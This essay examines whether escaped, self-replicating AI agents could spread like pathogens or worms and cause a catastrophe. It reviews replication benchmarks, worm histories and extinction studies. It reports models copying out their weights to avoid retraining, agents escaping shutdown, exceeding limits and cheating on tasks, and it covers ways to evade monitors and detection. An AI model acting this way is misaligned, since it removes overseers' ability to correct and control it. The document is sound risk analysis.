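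*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives the most explicit theory of how copies might multiply. In each interval, every agent tries to add members to the population, and some fraction of the agents shut down, run out of money or get caught. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and adds one agent, and a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval. The average agent then lasts five intervals and adds half an agent in total. R, the average number of agents that each agent adds, is therefore 0.5, and because this is below 1, the population dies out however large it was at first.

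That changes if agents work together and larger groups succeed more often. In one illustration, a group of 16 has a 10 per cent success rate, but needs 20 per cent for additions to match losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, so the success rate reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents, and a larger group grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it. It is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish in groups outlived solitary ones in poisoned water.

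The figure of 463 is an illustration, and it is sensitive to how much each doubling helps. If each doubling helped twice as much, the threshold would fall to about 86 agents, and if it helped half as much, the threshold would rise to more than 13,000. The model also assumes that one shared success lets every member of the group add more agents. If each success added a fixed number of agents instead, losses would overtake additions as the group grew. Crawley and Tanaka say they can't tell whether any present population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks only go up to 16 agents.

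If they are right about the general shape, an escaped agent differs from a pathogen in an important way. One infected person can start a pandemic because the virus needs no help from other infected people. An agent subject to an Allee effect would find it hardest to multiply when alone, so a developer would have much more to worry about if it lost control of several hundred agents at once than if it lost one.

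### Hosts and speed

A virus needs living cells to copy itself, but it has about eight billion potential human hosts, who feed themselves and travel. An agent needs computers, which require electricity and have to be paid for, and those that can run the largest models are scarce. Unlike human hosts, these computers also have owners who can switch them off.

Pathogens and escaped agents can both survive for a while without a host. Anthrax spores last for decades in soil. An agent's nearest counterpart to a spore is an inactive copy of its weights on a disk, which costs almost nothing to keep and works as well as before if someone runs it again.

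How fast an outbreak grows depends on the time between infections as well as on R. If two diseases have the same R, one that takes two days to pass from person to person will spread far faster than one that takes two weeks. Slammer's program was 376 bytes and fitted into a single packet of data, while a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes, roughly a billion times as large. A 400-gigabyte file takes about 53 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each copy could find a new machine immediately and make another copy every hour, one agent could become a million in less than a day. That would be hundreds of times slower than Slammer's early growth but much faster than COVID-19, whose early outbreaks typically doubled every few days.

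An agent would probably not get near that rate, because it would spend most of its time looking for machines. It could sometimes avoid the transfer, for instance by downloading a public copy of an open-weight model. A doubling every week would still be fast by medical standards, though quite slow by the standards of network operators.

### Variation and selection

Viruses make mistakes when they copy themselves, and the few mistakes that help them spread become common. This is how SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, produced several variants that spread faster than the original. Computers copy files exactly and can check the result, so selection among an escaped agent's copies could act only on differences in their notes, instructions and tools, unless the agent retrained itself.

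Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2026 that AI could begin to evolve. They distinguished a "breeder" setting, where people choose which systems get copied, from an "ecosystem", where systems reproduce on their own. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warned that such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, imperfect attempts to control their reproduction would favour systems that are good at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

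The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this is premature. In *What Does AI Want?*, he compares present AI systems to dogs, which people have bred for traits they like. These systems don't need to deceive or defeat anyone to survive, so he sees no reason to expect them to have the drives of wild animals. He particularly disliked the question, raised by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", because SARS-CoV-2 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers concede that the self-replication seen so far is not a product of evolution, but they think it could lead to evolution. They say the Wuhan comparison was about regulation, because people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have restricted them.

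Boudry seems right about the present. Nobody has yet said how much capacity to evolve would be too much, and *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable standard. But a history of evolving in the wild may matter less than Boudry suggests. Viruses become good at living in their hosts by evolving, whereas developers train agents directly to write programs, manage servers and find security flaws, so an agent could escape with most of the skills it needed without ever having evolved.

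Boudry also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become milder. This is a better argument against extinction than against a global catastrophe, which would take only about one death in 800 people. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population without wiping out its hosts. Some parasites do cause extinctions, such as a chytrid fungus that has wiped out dozens of amphibian species.

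### Concealment, immunity and countermeasures

Defenders are much more likely to stop an outbreak if they detect it early. People with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill, so health workers could find and isolate them, whereas those with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms.

A large model is easy to notice when it moves and when it runs. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the cybersecurity expert Watkins said that copying a full language model is unlike copying a small worm across a network. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. This objection is strongest for the biggest models on well-monitored networks, and weaker for small open-weight models and in data centres that routinely move files of this size.

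An agent could also decide to limit its activity to avoid detection, which no virus can do. Moore and colleagues raised this possibility for worms. Slammer's traffic exposed it because the worm kept sending it long after running out of computers to infect. If Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, they wrote, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and the worm could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines to do harm later.

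People who survive an infection usually gain some immunity automatically, but a computer that has been cleaned and not patched can be infected again the same day. However, a patch can be available before an attack begins. Microsoft released one for the flaw that Slammer used about six months before the worm appeared, and Slammer succeeded because many people had not installed it. By comparison, the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome.

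A patch also closes only one vulnerability, which was enough against Slammer because the worm had only one way in. A capable agent could look for another, and this is probably its largest advantage over both worms and viruses. A virus gets around a vaccine only if a suitable mutation happens to appear, which may take months or years, whereas an agent might read the security notice describing the patch and change its plan the same day.

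Planning also has disadvantages. An agent can misjudge its situation and do something that exposes it. Because its copies share weights, a trap that catches one may well catch the others unless they warn each other, and defenders could detect those warnings. Defenders can also plan, using their own AI systems. Boudry expects people to need "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt down any wild ones.

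### Whether harm comes with spread

A pathogen does its damage as it spreads. It takes over cells or poisons them, the body reacts, and some proportion of infected people die. Epidemiologists can estimate the death toll from how many people a disease will infect and what proportion of them it will kill. A virus that infected half the world's population and killed one in 400 of those infected would cause about ten million deaths, even though it has no aims.

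A lethal pathogen kills some proportion of the people it infects, but an agent can copy itself without killing anyone. A million copies on other people's servers would use electricity and processor time and run up large bills. To kill people, the agent would have to do something else with its copies, and succeed. A reproduction number (R) above 1 can therefore be most of what a lethal pathogen needs to cause a catastrophe, but for an agent it would show only that the copies were multiplying.

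Slammer is a partial exception, because it did harm just by spreading. It carried no destructive instructions, but infected machines sent out so much traffic that they blocked their own networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. An agent that spread as carelessly could accidentally cause similar disruption, which would be serious but far short of ten million deaths.

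Because an agent can spread without doing harm, it could also, in principle, wait to do harm until it had as many copies as it wanted. A deadly virus begins to kill while it is still rare, and the deaths alert people to it. Waiting could therefore help an agent avoid detection, but it would also give defenders who noticed it a chance to act before anyone was hurt.

### What stopped three computer worms

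Computer worms may be a closer comparison than pathogens. A commenter on one of Boudry's essays calls them a natural experiment. Self-copying programs have been circulating since the 1980s, some of them built to keep changing their form, and civilisation has not collapsed even though they have billions of machines to attack.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those then on the internet, though both numbers were rough guesses. Morris had tried to stop the worm from infecting the same machine repeatedly. But he worried that administrators would fake the signal that a copy was already present, so he made the worm ignore the signal one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines were unusable, which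 made the infection obvious. Administrators disconnected their sites, programmers at several universities took the worm apart, and within a few days they had distributed fixes.

The Slammer worm spread too fast for defenders to contain it. The number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because after about three minutes its copies were competing for bandwidth. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters relieved the networks and "did nothing to limit the spread". Slammer stopped spreading because it had run out of computers to infect. By comparison, the Code Red worm of 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000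 machines.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, is probably the most informative of the three, because its developers kept revising it. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but the worm still infected several million computers, with some estimates as high as 15 million. Infected machines looked for new instructions at a list of internet addresses that changed every day. A group of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, began registering or blocking those addresses before the worm's developers could use them. The developers then released a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250, and the group had to get help from registries in more than a hundred countries.

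The defenders largely kept the worm's creators from using it. Apart from distributing some spam and fake antivirus software in 2009, the creators did little with it, perhaps because so many people were watching. But nobody managed to remove the worm, and Microsoft still found it on about 1.7 million machines in late 2011, three years after the patch. This is about the closest historical case to an adversary that both spreads by itself and responds to countermeasures, although people did the planning, which took them weeks.

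The record is evidence that software can spread across the world without causing a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that a capable agent couldn't cause one. None of these three worms was programmed to do as much damage as possible, and Moore and colleagues thought Slammer's effects would probably have been far worse if it had been. All three also relied on a few fixed methods of getting in, so they stopped spreading once the vulnerable machines were infected or patched. An agent that could find new flaws would not run out of targets so quickly, but it would need far more of each machine's resources than Slammer, which took up only 376 bytes.

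### Invasive species

After the attack on Hugging Face, Perrigo (2026) wrote in TIME, in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, that the incident pointed to a possible AI escape and that invasive species could help people understand the risk. In some ways an invasive species is a better model than a pathogen. It needs a suitable habitat, as an agent needs suitable computers. It usually does harm by taking up resources or changing its surroundings, and once it is common it can be almost impossible to remove.

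Most introductions of species fail, however. By the "tens rule", a rule of thumb in ecology, about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about one pest for every thousand imports. The numbers vary widely between groups. The ecologists Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the fish, mammal and bird species introduced between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those spread.

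Small founding populations are especially likely to fail, partly because of the same Allee effect that Crawley and Tanaka apply to AI agents. The animals can't find mates, or are too few to watch for predators. The number of individuals released and the number of separate attempts are among the best predictors of whether an introduction succeeds. Several releases of starlings in the United States had apparently failed before Eugene Schieffelin released about 60 in New York's Central Park in 1890 and another 40 the following year. Their descendants, and perhaps those of some of the earlier birds, spread across the continent and grew to well over a hundred million.

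It is hard to say which of these failure rates would apply to an agent. The tens rule covers many species that arrived by accident in places that didn't suit them, whereas an agent trained to work with computers would already be suited to its environment. But if a lone agent usually fails, the chance that one eventually succeeds depends mostly on the number of attempts. A developer that loses an agent can investigate and try to prevent the next escape, but anyone whose first attempt with an open-weight model fails can try again with the same model.

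## Whether an agent can copy itself and survive

Nobody has measured R for an escaped agent, so the evidence that one could multiply comes from laboratory tests of self-replication. Success rates rose quickly between 2023 and 2026, but the tests differ so much that the rates are hard to compare. To interpret a success rate, it helps to know whether anyone told the agent to replicate, what defences the target machines had, which model the agent copied, and whether the copy could replicate in turn.

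In 2025, for example, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported an early success rate of 70 per cent for an open-weight model. But they gave the agent direct access to the target machine, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out, so the agent only had to install itself there and didn't have to break in.

### How researchers have tested self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested parts of the process separately. Its *RepliBench*, from April 2025, has 20 evaluations covering four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping that machine and staying out of human control for a long time (persistence). The agents worked in a sandbox, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

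*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, studied whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. It tested 21 models and put each agent in charge of an online service running on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work.

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to complete every step from breaking into a machine to running a copy on it. A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* how they built a worm driven by an AI model and released it into an isolated network of 33 machines.

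| Test | Told to replicate? | Defences | What the agent copied | Did copies make copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, one step at a time | Simulated, of varying strength | A model's weights, in some tasks | One task required it, and models struggled |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, but copies helped with the assigned job | None to overcome, since the agents had access | The agent's own service | Not tested |
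| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Yes | None, and one easy flaw per target | A full set of open weights and the agent's program | Yes, over three steps |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, by design | None, and at least one flaw per machine | The program in the main runs, and the weights in a separate test | Yes, for up to seven generations |

### Copying without instructions

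Zhang and colleagues never mentioned copying in their instructions. In one setting, they told the agent to keep its service's workload at a healthy level while demand rose. Starting more copies is the ordinary way to do this, so they counted a trial as overuse only if the agent started more copies than the job needed. Each model had ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 copies in total and never started more than the job needed. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, started 66 in total and started more than the job needed in every trial.

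In the other setting, an automatic process was gradually shutting down the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The reliable solution was to start a separate service that the process wasn't shutting down, which the researchers called an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four, while OpenAI's o4-mini never did. Claude Sonnet 4 also started too many copies in nine of the ten trials, which it never did in the first setting.

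The researchers concluded that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. This seems too strong. The agents had permission to manage the service, and their instructed goal was to keep it running. The "escaped" copies stayed on the same cluster, where an operator could delete them. The closed models' weights never moved, because the agents were using them over the internet. But the study is good evidence that a model's restraint in one task may be a poor guide to its restraint in another.

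Some of the comparisons rest on very few trials. When the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, o4-mini's rate of copying fell from 90 to 20 per cent. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, the rate rose to 30 per cent, which they took as a sign that the threat could override the ban. In ten trials, that rise is a single trial. Their results also contradict their statement that the Claude models obeyed the ban completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but Claude Sonnet 4 went on adding copies in all ten trials.

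*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updates the laboratory's work. It covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adds a scenario with limited resources and a persistent threat of termination. Six of the 13 models are closed, so an agent using one of them could copy its own program but not the model.

There is some evidence of agents trying to copy actual weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. However, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication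 in its evaluations by December 2025. So certain situations can lead an agent to copy itself, but there is little sign of agents doing so without an apparent reason. This makes accidental escapes somewhat less worrying, but not deliberate ones, since anyone who releases an agent on purpose can tell it to replicate.

### From separate steps to a whole sequence

In the first RepliBench results, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This is a low threshold, because a model can reach it by succeeding on about one try in 15. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check of the kind banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

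Scores then improved quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They were still best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

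An average of 60 per cent across separate tasks doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of replicating. An agent with that chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. AISI likewise says that a model that can do all the separate tasks in its benchmark might still fail to put them together, though one that can't do them probably can't replicate.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports how often agents completed the whole sequence. The researchers gave each agent the name of a target machine and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model. Each target had suitable processors, no defensive software and one easily exploited flaw. The targets also stored login details that gave an intruder control of the machine, which real websites rarely do.

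| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

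The paper's headline figures leave out runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for measuring ability, and someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse. The omission matters more for a closed model that nobody has tampered with, since GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Even so, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so current rates are probably higher.

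Copies could also make copies, though less reliably. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first machine, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The researchers started each stage from a saved copy that had worked, so a chain with only one try at each stage would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain, spreading from one rented machine to three others across three continents. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed one instruction at the start, but the researchers had set up each machine to point to the next.

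An agent that can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time, but when one copy failed, others tried again later. Each of the 15 runs started with one copy and lasted seven days. On average, the agent spread to about 20 of the 33 machines and reached five generations of copies. It could also read published descriptions of flaws disclosed after its model was trained, and use them to exploit those flaws.

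The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one flaw and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-protected network, or last long against active defenders. The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer spread across the internet in minutes. At first, the number of copies grew roughly linearly, rather than exponentially as in the early stages of an epidemic.

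Agents struggled at different stages in the two 2026 papers. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Guan's worm had more trouble breaking in, but installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it took over. The difference is probably due to software that Guan and colleagues wrote to handle most of the installation, after their agent kept making errors during it. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a skilled team could release than of what an agent could do by itself.

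### Copying a large model, a small model or only the program

In the Palisade tests, Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' computers. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which a strong model could set up a weaker one. The copies would have had only Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded much less often in the tests.

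To spread copies of itself, Claude would have had to copy out its own weights and probably find much more powerful hardware. By contrast, Qwen3.6-27B's weights are public, and it runs on one graphics processor. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that a large model might reduce its hardware needs, for example by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate it). But the smaller model would probably be less capable, and nobody had tested whether an agent could do this after escaping.

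An agent can also copy only its program, instructions and memory, and keep using the same model over the internet. These files can be tiny, and the copy can run on almost any computer and still be as capable as the original. But the copy depends on an account with the company that runs the model, which the company can close, so this isn't a full escape.

Much of the worm's spread was of roughly this kind. In the main experiments, Guan and colleagues ran the model on a shared set of processors, and the copies sent their questions there. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up the model on newly captured machines and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers avoided commercial models to show that no AI company could stop such a worm by cutting off its service.

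### What a lasting population needs

The longest of these experiments ran for a week, on machines that the researchers provided and kept running. An escaped agent would have to find its own machines. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model ran on two high-end graphics processors. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable processors, and suggests that finding vulnerable servers among them is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild. The agents in its experiments didn't have to search, because they already had the target's name.

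Renting machines avoids the search but costs money. According to the paper, a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. A thousand copies would cost about a million dollars a month. The agent would need a steady income, and usually an account that passed the hosting company's checks. In the first RepliBench tests, models persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but identity checks would have kept them out of most of the financial system unless a person helped. AISI expected better image generators to make such checks easier to pass.

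Stolen computing power costs the thief nothing, but the owner may notice the theft. R depends heavily on how long a copy lasts before that happens. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted ten days would have to replicate only once in that time for the population to hold its size, and each replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If those figures applied, population growth would depend much more on the supply of suitable machines than on the speed of replication. But an owner would probably notice an agent sooner than an ordinary intruder if the agent was using an expensive processor that the owner needed.

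Guan and colleagues chose not to give their worm any means of concealment, and it left consistent traces that security software could look for. Their tests did not include such software, so they provide little evidence about how much longer a copy would survive if it tried to hide.

Even an undetected copy needs upkeep, because machines restart, software changes and passwords expire. An agent that can't recover from such problems will lose its copies one by one. Liu and colleagues found that agents in their hacking tests often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they failed to correct their mistakes. A large group of copies may be sturdier than any single copy. In Guan's network, copies that lost access to one processor switched to another, and surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had cleaned.

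### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company would have fewer of these problems, because the weights, hardware and electricity are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026, found that agents inside four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down.

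METR found that where progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or rebuilding an existing program, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

The evidence about motive came largely from agents that routinely cheated or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, either to finish them or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent trying to finish a task might start a hidden process to do so, but it would have less reason to keep that process running for months.

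A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, to judge how much opportunity one would have. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but those monitors were not reading the researcher's notes, which would have exposed the plan almost immediately. METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do most of their difficult thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read. That judgment depends on models continuing to reason in words that people can follow.

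The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was more sceptical about current abilities. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had shown rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviours in laboratories, but usually failed in basic ways or were detected. A loss of control would require a model to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, which the report described as "beyond current systems". Both assessments predate the incidents of July 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, so their conclusions about what agents could not do may be out of date.

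Later reviews were also cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, treats the replication tests as evidence of component abilities, not of an ability to cause full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, from October, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it examined conflicted. That review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the much stronger results of 2026. But it also warns that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, and this limit applies to newer tests too. A fully realistic replication test would mean releasing an agent on the internet to see whether it survives, which nobody can do safely.

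### Is survival the danger, or a sign of ability?

AI companies once treated self-replication as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's safety policy originally said that a model able to replicate autonomously would require stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company demoted this ability to a "checkpoint" that didn't automatically require them, and in 2026 it removed the ability from the list of those that did. OpenAI moved self-replication into a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which recounts these changes, argues that the ability is still very important because no single action can shut an agent down once it starts to spread.

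A reasonable argument for the demotion is that an agent that could survive alone would have to be good at hacking, earning money and planning, and a model with those skills would be dangerous whether or not it copied itself. On this view, self-replication is mainly a sign of general ability, and developers would do better to watch for the other skills directly. AISI itself says the possible consequences range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

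But the 2026 tests suggest that self-replication is a poor sign of general ability. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate and outperformed the larger Qwen3.5-122B. Guan and colleagues built their worm around a small model of a kind that earlier evaluations had rated as too weak, and made up for its weaknesses with better software. A model may therefore be able to spread well before it can do much else that is dangerous.

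This also weakens the case for treating survival as the main danger, because the models that spread most easily may be among the least capable of causing a catastrophe. A population of them could be as hard to remove as the Conficker worm and do as little with the machines it infects. But a company's safety policy covers only its own models, and all the models shown to copy their own weights between machines in these tests were ones anybody could download.

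## From a surviving agent to a global catastrophe

An escaped agent could survive for years and be little more than a nuisance. A global catastrophe also requires the last two of the five premises to hold, that the agent turns its resources into catastrophic harm and that everyone else fails to stop it. Nobody can test either premise directly. The evidence comes from paper studies, exercises about invented crises, and the record of attacks by people, so it is much thinner than the evidence about self-replication.

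### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone and setting aside whether it would want to.

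They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as saying that the researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. Vermeer goes a little further in the magazine, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

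The third route was deliberately heating the planet with manufactured gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Ordinary emissions wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers considered this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to their hypothesis. However, they were unclear about what an AI would contribute, and it would have to hide an enormous chemical industry from international monitors.

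According to the study, an AI could succeed by any of these routes only if it aimed to cause extinction, controlled key physical systems, could deceive or persuade people for long enough, and could keep running after the people who maintain its machines were dead. Combining the routes would make the task easier, since survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

These are the requirements for killing everyone, but a global catastrophe requires much less. An attack that killed ten million people would leave about 799 in every 800 alive, so there would still be people to run the power stations. The agent also wouldn't need to aim for extinction, because it could pursue some other goal regardless of who died.

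The lower threshold makes the most difference for nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even one per cent of the smaller figure is 20 million deaths. RAND's conclusion about extinction therefore gives little reason to think that a nuclear war would fall short of a global catastrophe.

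This route depends on whether an agent could start a war. The RAND researchers considered three ways this could happen: a government gives AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI deceives the people who make them, or an AI takes control of nuclear weapons without permission. The first doesn't involve an escape, and *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) notes that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. Taking control of the weapons would require access to some of the most closely guarded systems in the world.

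Deception requires less access, but at least one accidental false alarm has failed to deceive the officers who saw it. In November 1979, computers at the US air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise by mistake. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. An agent would have to falsify data from several independent sources at once, or choose a moment when leaders were already frightened enough to skip the checks.

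### A pathogen as the agent's weapon

An escaped agent might cause a catastrophe by bringing about the release of an actual pathogen. If the disease were lethal and contagious, the harm would come as it spread, so the R that matters would be the disease's, not the agent's. The agent would need to survive only until the release, and after that doctors and vaccine makers would have to stop the catastrophe.

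Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all AI leaders, when asked in private what worries them most, name a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. They mainly worry about a person using AI to make one, which the article calls plausible rather than likely. It also describes a survey in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and gave the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both estimates assume some effort to reduce the risk, and without it they rise above 20 per cent.

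But the survey counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as catastrophic. An event could qualify with a tenth of the deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind, or with none if it did enough damage. The estimates also include harm that people cause on purpose, so they are weak evidence about an agent acting alone.

In June 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies signed an open letter about this danger. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised the letter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

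Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for Congress to make the sellers check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. It also calls for the same checks for machines that make DNA, and for records that would let investigators trace a threat that got past screening. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, and the heads of two of them, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed it.

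The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". An escaped agent that could answer such questions still couldn't do the laboratory work itself. The RAND researchers thought it would need either human help or robots much more versatile than today's. It might pay people to help or trick them into it, but any of them could become suspicious. No deliberate release by people has caused anywhere near ten million deaths.

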